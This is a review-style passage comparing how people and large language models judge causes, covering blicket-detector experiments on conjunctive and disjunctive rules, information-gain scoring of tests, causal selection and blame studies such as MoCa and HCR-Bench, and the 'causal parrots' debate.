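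A workshop version of the study, *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*, reports the same results. In both versions, Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the preference for chains must be at least partly present in language, because the models learned mainly from text and had never intervened in the world. But the results show at most that text is enough to produce a similar preference in a model. People might still acquire the preference by handling objects and seeing what happens, and then write about causes in a way that reflects it.

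## Do models experiment to find causes as people do?

In the experiments on useless drugs, the researchers decided which patients took the drug. Outside the laboratory, people can often run their own tests by flipping a switch, leaving out an ingredient or trying two things together. Psychologists study this with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. Participants can't identify blickets by looking at them, so they must test objects on the machine to work out which are blickets and what rule determines when it lights up.

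Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, just as either smoke or steam can set off a kitchen alarm. Under a conjunctive rule, the machine needs all the blickets together, as a car needs both fuel and a charged battery. In some versions any two blickets are enough, which is the same rule when there are only two. Adults often miss conjunctive rules, and so did most of the language models researchers tested in 2025.

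### A rule that children accept and adults miss

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues compared 32 four-year-olds with a larger group of undergraduates. Everyone first watched an experimenter demonstrate the machine. Some saw individual objects switch it on. The others saw every object fail alone and one pair succeed, so their rule had to be conjunctive.

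The experimenter then brought out three new objects, D, E and F. D and E each failed alone, and D and F together switched the machine on. Nobody tried F alone, so F might be enough by itself and D might do nothing, or the machine might need both. Someone who has just seen the same machine work only with a pair should lean towards the second answer and call D a blicket. In the first round, 63% of the children in the conjunctive group did so, compared with 22% of the adults.

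Young children may simply say yes more often, and they did also call E a blicket more often than adults did. But that can't account for the whole difference, because the children also changed their answers more in response to the demonstrations:

| Called D a blicket, both rounds | After conjunctive demonstrations | After disjunctive demonstrations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 66% | 19% | 47 points |
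| Adults | 23% | 6% | 17 points |

Each group had only 16 children, who took part one at a time, while the adults answered on paper during a lecture. But later studies support the finding. *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) again found that four-year-olds accepted the conjunctive rule when the evidence favoured it, but adults tended not to. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru.

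*When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) offers two explanations. Adults' greater experience may have taught them that causes usually work separately, or young minds may be more exploratory whatever they have learned. In a task about people's behaviour rather than machines, Gopnik and colleagues found that preschoolers and adolescents accepted an unusual explanation more easily than six-year-olds or adults, so flexibility does not simply decline with age.

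### The first machines to try it

The children in these studies watched someone else's tests. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five experiment for themselves on a virtual detector with three objects. The children took less than half a minute on average to light up the detector, then kept playing for several more minutes. Under both rules, they ran about 12 tests and tried between four and five of the seven possible combinations. Afterwards, they were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, but they made many mistakes.

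In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave a simplified version of this detector to programs that learn by trial and error. After up to three million training steps, the programs could solve the versions they had practised on, but they did badly on versions the researchers had held back. The study also tested two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, on written descriptions. Neither could work out the causal structure from the observations, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026).

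Google's LaMDA did no better. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that it scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on the four versions of the Lucas task, compared with 3.42 on an easy question about gears. The paper suggests that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world, not just learning from language. Models that learned mainly from text have since done much better, so real-world exploration does not look strictly necessary.

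### How much can one test reveal?

To judge how well someone experiments, researchers count the explanations that each test rules out. With four objects there are 15 possible sets of blickets, leaving out the empty set. Each could go with either rule, which makes 30 hypotheses. If all the remaining hypotheses are equally likely, the information gained from a test is:

Information gain = log2(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

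The unit is the bit. A test that halves the list of hypotheses gives one bit, so narrowing 30 hypotheses to one takes log2(30), or about 4.9 bits.

Suppose the first test is object A alone. If the machine switches on, eight disjunctive hypotheses survive, one for each set that contains A. Only one conjunctive hypothesis survives, in which A is the sole blicket. That leaves 9 of the 30, a gain of 1.74 bits. If the machine stays off, the other 21 survive and the gain is only 0.51 bits. The same count for larger first tests gives this table, where the average weights each result by how likely it is:

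| Objects in the first test | Hypotheses left if on | Hypotheses left if off | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 21 | 0.88 bits |
| Two | 15 | 15 | 1.00 bit |
| Three | 21 | 9 | 0.88 bits |
| Four | 30 | 0 | 0 bits |

The best opening move is therefore to test two objects together. Most people find it more natural to try the objects one at a time, and this habit makes conjunctive rules slower to find. Suppose that A and B are the blickets:

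| Test | Hypotheses left, disjunctive machine | Hypotheses left, conjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 9 | 21 |
| B alone | 4 | 16 |
| C alone | 2 | 13 |
| D alone | 1 | 11 |

On the disjunctive machine, four tests are enough to find the answer. On the conjunctive machine, the same four tests all fail and leave 11 hypotheses. The participant then has to try pairs, of which there are six. If the pairs are tried in random order, finding the right one takes three or four tries on average, for a total of about 7.5 tests. The worst case is 10 tests in total.

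However, whether a conjunctive rule takes longer to find than a disjunctive one depends on where the search begins. If the participant starts with all four objects on the machine and leaves out one at a time, the results in the two columns swap. The conjunctive machine switches off whenever a blicket is missing, so four tests identify the two blickets and the rule. The disjunctive machine stays on every time, so 11 hypotheses remain.

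This way of scoring is limited because it counts only the hypotheses on the researcher's list, and repeating a test does not help distinguish between them. The children in the 2022 study often repeated combinations and varied the order in which they put the objects on. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering other possibilities, such as that the order matters, which would make the extra tests sensible.

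### Models that expect "or"

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the detector into a text game. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. At each step the model put one object on the machine or took one off, and the game reported whether the light was on. The model had up to 32 steps and could stop early. It then had to say whether each object was a blicket, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about every object.

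The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2024), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's QwQ, all available by March 2025. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the conjunctive rule than under the disjunctive one. GX-Chen and colleagues call the gap between the rules a disjunctive bias. For comparison, they wrote a program that always takes the step with the highest expected information gain. It solved every game and needed about the same number of steps under both rules, as expected from the symmetry between adding objects and leaving them out.

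The models' answers leaned towards the disjunctive rule even when the instructions explained the word "blicket" in different ways. The wording could have mattered because, if blickets are things that make the machine go, a model might reasonably answer that an object that never works alone is not a blicket. One version of the instructions therefore described blickets as having "blicketness" inside them, wording that Lucas and colleagues had used to suggest that amounts might add up. Another version defined blickets mathematically. Chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the bias either.

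A model can fail this game by choosing poor tests or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good ones. To separate the two, GX-Chen and colleagues gave four of the models finished records of tests on eight objects, including records from the reference program, which always contained enough information to settle the answer. Under the conjunctive rule, every model did better with the reference program's records than with records from GPT-4o's own exploration. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o was still worse on conjunctive than on disjunctive machines. When DeepSeek-R1 chose its own tests, it sometimes eliminated hypotheses more slowly than a program that moved objects at random. So R1's main weakness was experimenting, while GPT-4o, the most efficient explorer among the models, also had trouble with inference.

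GX-Chen and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the information gained, across models, prompts and rules (rank correlation 0.76). It correlated much more weakly with the number of different combinations tried (0.33). Models that took more steps were less accurate (−0.35), as were models that wrote longer answers (−0.30). These correlations do not establish that thinking longer does harm, because they pool both rules, and a harder game could easily produce more steps, longer answers and more errors at once.

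### More like adults than like children?

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave a written version of the Lucas task to eight models, which were some of those already named plus Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, and compared the answers with the data from Gopnik and colleagues. After demonstrations of a conjunctive machine, most of the models still tended to deny that the ambiguous object was a blicket, as adults do, while four-year-olds tended to accept it. The researchers suggest that the models learned this preference for disjunctive rules from text written mostly by adults. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the preference could also arise if disjunctive rules are more common in the world.

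A second comparison, which GX-Chen and colleagues take as a further sign of bias, is less convincing. In games with three objects, the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the disjunctive rule, whereas the children in the 2022 study explored about equally under both rules. But anyone who starts with single objects will solve a disjunctive machine sooner and has less reason to continue. A later experiment found that adults also stop sooner under the disjunctive rule, and the children may have kept going because they were enjoying themselves.

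The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues tried makes the model consider more possibilities before it acts:

1. The model writes a set of different hypotheses as short computer programs, for example "the light is on if objects 0 and 7 are both on the machine". The researchers tried sets of 16 to 96.
2. The method discards duplicates and treats all the remaining hypotheses as equally likely, however odd they seem.
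3. The model chooses the step that it expects to eliminate the most hypotheses.
4. A computer runs every hypothesis against the results so far and deletes those that fail.
5. The model chooses another step, and the process repeats.

With enough hypotheses, the model explored more efficiently and did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones, even with eight objects. This suggests that the models could represent a conjunctive rule but seldom gave it enough weight. The improvement comes from the whole procedure, though, because ordinary code eliminates hypotheses, which the model has to do itself in the unaided game. The method also depends on the true rule being among the proposals. With eight objects there are 510 hypotheses, so even a set of 96 covers less than a fifth of them.

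### 306 adults on the same machine

When GX-Chen and colleagues published their study, the evidence that adults miss conjunctive rules came from experiments in which they only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adults do better when they can experiment. They recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 online and gave them a machine with four objects, two of which worked. They called the objects "nexioms" in case participants had read about blickets.

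A third of the participants chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Another third each watched the tests and results of one of these active participants. The remaining third proposed tests of their own, but the results they received came from an active participant's tests. Half of each group had a conjunctive machine, and this is how they did:

| Conjunctive machine | Found exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
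|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Observers saw the same evidence as the active participants but learned less from it. Choosing the tests may help because people test what they are wondering about, although observers in an online study may also just pay less attention. Samiei and colleagues conclude from the proposers' results that planning tests helps little unless people see what their own tests do. That may be true, but the proposers' task was also confusing, because the results they saw did not come from the tests they had planned. They scored 12%, close to the 6% expected from picking a set of objects at random.

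Samiei and colleagues argue that adults failed in earlier experiments largely because they could only watch. But those experiments deliberately left the last step ambiguous to reveal what people expected, and an active participant can remove the ambiguity with one more test. Adults can therefore find a conjunctive rule when they gather decisive evidence, and may still expect a disjunctive one when the evidence is unclear. Even with full control, they found the disjunctive rule easier. On the disjunctive machine, 48 of 51 active participants identified both the objects and the rule correctly, compared with 34 of 51 on the conjunctive machine.

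They also ran more tests on the conjunctive machine, an average of 9.6 compared with 6.4. The 34 who succeeded averaged 11.2, so the 17 who failed must have averaged about 6. Testing four single objects and two pairs takes six tests, so many of those 17 probably stopped before they had enough evidence.

### Six models against the average adult

Samiei and colleagues gave the active version to six models, with 24 trials for each rule. Four of the models date from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two were DeepSeek's "reasoner" and "chat" models, for which the paper gives no version or date. An answer counted as fully correct if both the objects and the rule were right:

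| | Fully correct, conjunctive | Fully correct, disjunctive | Average tests in correct conjunctive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
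| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

Every model did worse on the conjunctive machine, as adults did. The drop was 27 percentage points for adults, 8 for GPT-5 and 67 for DeepSeek-reasoner, so a disjunctive bias found in both people and models can be much weaker or much stronger in a model. DeepSeek-chat succeeded only once, which is about what random guessing would produce.

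Samiei and colleagues write that models still lag behind the best human explorers on conjunctive rules. They define the best explorers as participants with perfect accuracy and include six for each rule. Any group selected this way scores 100%, and GPT-5's best six trials would too. All 34 adults who solved the conjunctive machine meet the definition, but the paper does not explain how the researchers chose six of them.

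GPT-5 scored 92%, compared with 67% for the average active adult. If every trial were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 40 experiments. But the trials were not fully independent, because there are only six ways to choose two blickets from four objects and GPT-5 was tested on each four times at a temperature of 0. Some of its successes may therefore be near-repeats. It is safer to say that GPT-5 was at least as accurate as the average adult and probably more so. GPT-5 mini was about as accurate as adults, and the other four models were clearly less accurate on the conjunctive machine.

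The claim that models explore less efficiently needs a similar qualification. In the conjunctive trials that it solved, GPT-5 needed slightly fewer tests than successful adults, though more than the selected six, who averaged 8.5. An ideal searcher would need roughly five, since identifying one hypothesis among 30 takes 4.9 bits and a test yields at most one bit on average. By this standard everyone was inefficient, including the selected six. But the human participants didn't learn until after testing that there were only two possible rules, so they may have used some tests to check possibilities that the ideal searcher never has to consider. Models may waste tests for a different reason, because they prefer tests that fit their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this preference with an adapted blicket task.

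Samiei and colleagues also state that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. Their experiment can't establish this, because all six models chose their own tests, so there were no observers to compare them with. The nearest evidence comes from GX-Chen and colleagues, whose models did better with the reference program's records than with GPT-4o's. But the program's records contained better evidence, whereas the human observers saw the same evidence as the people they watched. A fair comparison would test whether a model did better or worse with the adults' records than when it ran its own experiments.

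GPT-5 has little room left to improve on the four-object version of the task, so that version is no longer very useful for testing newer models. The eight-object version is much harder, but GX-Chen and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier on it, and neither study tested people on it.

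## Do models pick out causes and assign blame as people do?

A conjunctive blicket detector lights up only when objects A and B are on it together. Suppose A has been on the machine all day, a visitor adds B, and the light comes on. Most people would probably say that B caused the light, although A was just as necessary. They are judging what caused one particular event, and knowing the machine's general rule does not settle that.

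General claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", describe what philosophers call type causation. Claims about a particular case, such as "Fred's smoking caused his lung cancer", describe token causation. The claim about Fred could be false even though smoking causes lung cancer and Fred smoked, because asbestos might have caused his cancer.

An event can be a token cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as in the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks. In a variant, Suzy's rock smashes the window and Billy's flies through the empty frame a moment later. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* describes a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles this variant by holding some of the actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the glass and then remove Suzy's throw, the window doesn't break, so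 her throw counts as a cause.

But under this definition, one event often has several causes. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, and people usually name the spark as the cause. Psychologists call this choice causal selection.

### The pen story

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published an experiment on causal selection. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, and she has repeatedly emailed reminders of the rule. An assistant and Professor Smith both take pens. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

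If a pen would have remained had either person taken none, both acts were equally necessary. The causal graph then gives no reason to single out the professor, so probability theory cannot be used to judge whether participants chose correctly. A model can be wrong about other parts of the story, such as whether a pen would have been left if the assistant had taken none. But for "who caused the problem?", researchers can only compare a model's answers with people's, so studies in this area mainly measure how closely models resemble people.

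### Why do people name the rule-breaker?

One explanation is that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and they imagine some more readily than others. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) traces this idea to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a fatal car accident and proposed that people mentally undo abnormal events before normal ones. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that norms help determine which alternatives seem relevant. People can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule, in which case the receptionist would have a pen. They have less reason to imagine the assistant not taking a pen, because she did nothing unusual.

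Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe turned this idea into a formula in 2017:

Causal strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

The probabilities here describe how readily people imagine each possibility, which depends on rules as well as on how often events happen. Necessity is the chance that the outcome would not happen if we removed the cause and left everything else the same. Sufficiency is the chance that the outcome happens when the cause is present and we imagine the other events afresh.

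Suppose that people imagine the professor taking pens 20% of the time and the assistant taking them 80% of the time. If the desk is empty only when both take pens, the professor's strength is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The assistant's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If either of them alone would have emptied the desk, neither act was necessary and each was sufficient, so the order reverses:

| | Professor | Assistant |
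|---|---|---|
| Desk is empty only if both take pens | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Desk is empty if either takes pens | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In two experiments, Icard and colleagues found, as predicted, that when either of two events was enough to cause an outcome by itself, people rated an event as less of a cause if it broke a norm.

A rival explanation is that participants answer a question about responsibility. According to *Two types of typicality*, people who say that someone caused an outcome usually mean something closer to "is responsible for it", and the professor is responsible for breaking the rule and so for the outcome. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues instead that moral considerations are part of the ordinary ability to think about causes, so their influence need not be a distortion or a misunderstanding.

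The evidence for the responsibility view is mixed. Nie, Zhang and colleagues note in *MoCa* (2023) that people are more likely to name a machine as the cause if it malfunctioned than if it worked properly. A machine is an odd thing to hold responsible. The reversal in the table is also hard to explain by blame, since the professor breaks the same rule in both versions. But people judge someone who knowingly causes harm more harshly than someone who acts in ignorance, which fits the responsibility view well.

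All of these explanations predict the usual answer to the pen story. A language model might name the professor for any of these reasons, or because it is repeating a well-known result from its training text. The version in which either person could have emptied the desk would be a better test.

### Colliding balls

Rules and blame play no part when one ball hits another, yet people still judge causes by what would have happened otherwise. In 2021, Tobias Gerstenberg, Noah Goodman, David Lagnado and Joshua Tenenbaum set out an account of these judgments called the counterfactual simulation model. Participants watch a clip in which ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate. They then rate how far A caused B to go through. On this account, people reach an answer roughly as follows:

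1. They imagine the scene without A and work out where B was heading before the collision.
2. Because they can't judge the path exactly, they allow for small errors, as if running the scene many times with slight variations.
3. The more often B misses the gate in these imagined runs, the more strongly they say that A caused it to go through.

If B was heading well wide of the gate, it might miss in 95 of 100 runs, and A gets a high rating. If B was already heading for the gate and A only changed its angle a little, B might miss in 10 runs, and A gets a low rating. In both clips A hits B and B goes through, so the difference in ratings is hard to explain using only what actually happened.

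A model that fails this task may have trouble seeing the scene rather than reasoning about causes, since it must see where B was heading to work out what B would have done without A. Across all the models in CogGym, the average R² with human answers was 0.39 for text experiments, 0.29 for images and 0.14 for video. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to extract physical properties and motion from continuous scenes.

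### MoCa: which details change the answer?

Tests that use written stories don't depend on a model's vision. Nie and colleagues collected 144 stories about causes from 20 published papers, and another 62 about whether an action was morally permissible. In one of the causal stories, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break. For every story, 25 people recruited online answered yes or no.

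Two experts also recorded which of six factors each causal story contained:

- whether the outcome needed all the events or just one of them
- whether the event was normal or abnormal
- whether the norm was a rule or only a matter of what usually happens
- whether the person knew they were doing something abnormal or against a rule
- whether the person acted or failed to act
- whether the event came early or late

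Nie and colleagues classed a story as "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They sorted the models' answers in the same way and counted how often the classes matched. Here are some of the results for the causal stories:

| Model | Same class as people | Telling "yes" stories from "no" stories (chance is 0.5) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
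| GPT-4 (2023) | 43% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5, davinci-003 (2022) | 41% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Claude v1 (2023) | 36% | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 35% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 34% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Alpaca 7B (2023) | 32% | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The larger models generally matched people better, but even GPT-4's score was modest. The three classes were almost equally common, so always answering "no" would have scored 35%. Which model was most humanlike depends on the measure. Alpaca, a small model, had the lowest average error, probably because it kept its answers near 50%, but it could barely tell the "yes" stories from the "no" stories. GPT-4 gave more extreme answers, so its errors were larger when its answers differed from people's.

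To help explain these scores, Nie and colleagues measured how much each factor changed the answers. For normality, they subtracted the average probability of a "yes" in stories where the event was normal from the average in stories where it was abnormal. The difference was about 25 percentage points for people and larger for davinci-003. The smallest models showed no preference for abnormal events.

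People were more inclined to name an event as the cause when it broke a rule than when it was merely unusual. GPT-4 and Claude v1 showed a similar preference, but davinci-003 and ChatGPT strongly favoured unusual events. Even so, davinci-003 matched people's answers nearly as often as GPT-4 did.

The models sometimes disagreed with people even when they had read the stories correctly. When Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain ten answers on the causal stories that differed from people's, the small GPT-3 model Curie misstated the facts in eight, while GPT-4 misstated none. In a separate test, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 identified the causal factors in the stories with 85.5% accuracy after seeing a few examples. A model can evidently recognise a factor without giving it the weight that people do.

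The figures for individual factors should be read with some caution, though. The stories came from different experiments, so those with abnormal events may have differed from the rest in other ways. The analysis also pools stories in which all the events were necessary with stories in which any one was enough. If Icard and colleagues are right, abnormality should have opposite effects in these two kinds of story, which an average would hide.

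### Do newer models match people on causal selection?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. CogGym's results by topic do not separate questions about causal selection and blame from other questions. No study appears to have repeated the *MoCa* analysis with current models.

The nearest successor is HCR-Bench, introduced in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. It has 1,093 yes-or-no questions about the causes of particular events, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the human consensus. Models released between 2023 and early 2025 scored between 55% and 65% when asked directly, while always answering "yes" would have scored 54%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 64%. Two later models scored lower: GPT-4o (2024) got 59%, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which was trained to reason at length, got 57%.

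These scores look less poor when compared with those of individual people. Four participants who answered 100 of the questions averaged 66%. Scoring against the consensus treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote, so an ordinary person's answers will often be marked wrong. The test is therefore better at finding models that differ greatly from people than at showing which model is closest to them.

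HCR-Bench is also less independent of the earlier work than its size suggests. GPT-4o wrote 930 of its stories by giving existing ones a new setting. Each new story kept the original's answer, and nobody checked whether people would judge it the same way. The originals came from BIG-Bench, a public collection to which Nie and colleagues had submitted an early version of their own stories.

### Responsibility, blame and what someone could have known

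Studies of responsibility and blame have tested more recent models. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning inside one of them but chooses it anyway, and a soldier who also knows this carries out the order. The model rates how responsible each person is and, separately, how much blame each deserves, using "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

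The best model, Grok 4.3 (2026), chose the same level as the human raters 58% of the time, averaged over the responsibility and blame questions and four prompt styles. Its ranking of the people within a story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the human ranking. Most models matched the exact human level more often for responsibility, but their rankings were closer to the human ones for blame. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models could identify which people deserved more blame without matching the human ratings of how much they deserved.

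The "human" answers, however, came from two psychology experts. They agreed with each other on 87% of the questions, and Yu and colleagues discarded the rest. The 58% therefore measures agreement with two experts on the questions they agreed on, and ordinary people might have answered differently.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, used a larger human baseline from an earlier study of kidney transplants. In the scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. When asked whether that patient was responsible for the harmful behaviour, people averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale and the models averaged 4.43.

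However, models gave the patient much lower ratings of fault for not receiving the kidney than people did. Nearly every model's ratings of responsibility and fault also dropped sharply when the patient had no access to information about the risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. Models gave about the same ratings to a patient who had received false advice as to one who had received no advice.

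The human result is the surprising one, because Nie and colleagues list knowledge among the factors that affect people's judgments. The result may be specific to this scenario, and another human sample could narrow the gap.

People and models differed most in deciding who should get a kidney. Of the human participants, 68% gave it to the patient without the harmful habit. Models did so in 9% of answers with extended reasoning and 25% without it, and usually chose at random instead. But this decision is a question about fairness, and a model can give the same answer as people about who caused an illness without basing treatment on the cause.

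### Omissions, and sharing blame with a partner

People usually judge a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. Cushman and Young (2011) found that this is mainly because people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the harm than someone who fails to act.

People sometimes count omissions as causes. In one HCR-Bench story, a maintenance worker forgets to oil a machine. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and knows how to oil it but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Oiling it was not Kate's job, but the consensus answer is that her inaction caused the breakdown.

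*OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which models showed a stronger omission bias than people. The comparison used only 13 pairs of stories and few model families. It also measured moral judgments, so it doesn't show whether the models see omissions as weaker causes or object to harmful acts for some other reason.

The studies described so far tested judgments of other people's conduct. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) instead compares how 764 people and 800 simulated participants, played by Llama 3.3 70B (2024), divided credit and blame between themselves and a partner in a game. People in a safer position than their partner claimed 47% of the credit on average after a good outcome, but accepted only 30% of the blame after a bad one. Llama's simulated players in the same position gave themselves 43% of both. These more even-handed answers may just be noncommittal,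 since Llama chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds.

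## Do similar answers come from similar processes?

Llama's even-handed split of credit and blame may have come from weighing what each partner did or just from favouring the middle of the scale, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Likewise, someone who says that a power cut would put the lights out may have thought through the wiring or just remembered the last power cut.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe this problem using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. Two systems can solve the same problem (Marr's computational level) with different representations and steps (his algorithmic level). On the collider, a reasoner could reach the same answer by calculating with the noisy-OR, imagining a few cases, or recalling similar questions. A fitted causal Bayes net only summarises the answers, so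 it can't show which method the reasoner used.

### Do models only repeat what people have written?

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models can talk about causes without reasoning about them. In their main example, a scientist measures altitude and temperature in many places and, with some further assumptions, infers that higher altitude makes the air colder. A language model can take the same conclusion from an encyclopedia. Zečević and colleagues suggest that understanding means learning from the measurements rather than reading the conclusion.

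Zečević and colleagues start from a theorem that observations of a system can't establish what causes what without added causal assumptions. They point out that a model can still get causal claims from its training text, because people have already worked them out and written them down. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to predict that text.

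Proving this would require finding the causal facts in the training text, showing that repeating them best served the training objective, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and tested only the third. In one test, they told models that A causes B and B causes C, then asked whether A causes C. The chains had up to ten letters. GPT-3 (2020) answered 45% of the 20 questions correctly, Luminous (2022) 50%, and Meta's OPT (2022) 20%. GPT-4 (2023) answered all 20 correctly, but the questions were already public and may have been in its training data.

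The low scores show that the older models reasoned badly, but not that they recited their correct answers. A smaller test with invented words is more informative. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, while GPT-3 got none right. A model could not have learned from its training text what a "Quab" causes, so GPT-4 must have used the prompt. Even if it had learned the general pattern from many similar sentences, applying a general pattern to new material is a large part of what people call reasoning, so calling it a "parrot" would tell us little. Stored facts also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) still treated the causes in a collider as independent when random strings replaced their names.

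The parrot argument is stronger against tests of real-world knowledge. Zečević and colleagues discuss a collection of 108 pairs of variables on which other researchers had reported high scores for language models. One pair is the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. The models saw only the names of the variables and had to say which causes which. They had no data to reason from, so a model could do well by knowing facts. But Zečević and colleagues note that people also recall the answer when asked about altitude and temperature, without consulting measurements.

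The opposing claim is that models have learned structured representations of how things work, often called world models. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, explain that a rule in such a representation should apply in the same way to any object. For example, if a painting or Chicago is north of someone, it is still north of them after they turn around. A reasoner that gets this right for Chicago but wrong for the painting is probably relying on something other than the rule.

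### Competence and performance

That last step is less secure than it looks, because a system can have an ability and fail to use it. Psychologists call the ability competence and the behaviour on a given occasion performance. For example, Lupyan found in 2013 that people who can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones sometimes still say that 798 is odd. Few would conclude from such mistakes that these people don't know what an even number is.

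The distinction matters for models too. A model may represent the right causal structure and still answer wrongly because of the question's format or because it has no room to write out its reasoning. It may also answer correctly without the competence the test is meant to measure, for example by using the two-number shortcut that works on most CLadder questions of one type.

Studdiford and Lupyan object that researchers often apply the distinction unevenly. When a model solves one version of a problem but fails on another with the same structure, researchers conclude that it only matches patterns, yet they tend to blame a lapse of attention when a person does the same.

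People's reasoning depends on the subject matter, which psychologists call a content effect. Consider the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." Many people find it convincing because the conclusion is true. But it is invalid, because it has the same form as "All flowers need water, and dogs need water, so dogs are flowers." *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), by Lampinen and colleagues, reports a similar effect in early language models. However, the validity of these arguments depends only on their logical form, whereas most everyday causal questions also require knowledge of the world.

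### Soup, stew and coffee

Studdiford and Lupyan therefore wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, each with a blank and two possible answers. Some were about the outcome of an action and others about its likely cause. In January 2025, 142 people recruited online answered 55 questions each, or about 18 people per question. The October 2026 version of the study compares their answers with those of 46 models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Google's Gemma 4 (2026). Earlier versions covered fewer models.

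Three of the questions concern the same soup and the same stove. The answers of Gemma 3 27B (2025) are shown for comparison:

| Question | Answer scored as correct | People who chose it | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove, and Ali turns the stove on. Does the soup get warmer or colder? | Warmer | 85% | Right |
| The soup is on the table, and Ali turns the stove on. Does the soup get warmer or colder? | Colder | 31% | Wrong |
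| Ali turns the stove on, and the soup gets colder. Was it on the table or the stove? | Table | 95% | Wrong |

Almost everyone could infer from the soup being cold that it had been on the table, but most people failed to predict that soup on the table would get colder. In further questions that differed only in the object, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

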